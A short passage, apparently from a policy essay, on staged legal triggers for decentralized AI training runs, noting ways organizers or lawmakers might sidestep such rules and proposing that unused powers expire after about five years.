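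Organizers might avoid a trigger by stopping just below it, withholding the token count, or passing a half-trained model to another group. Lawmakers could also lose interest, or weaken the rule once the trigger is met. Automatic stages make that harder, but they also lock in assumptions that may prove wrong. An expiry date would help. If no decentralized run had come close to the next stage after, say, five years, the unused powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them.
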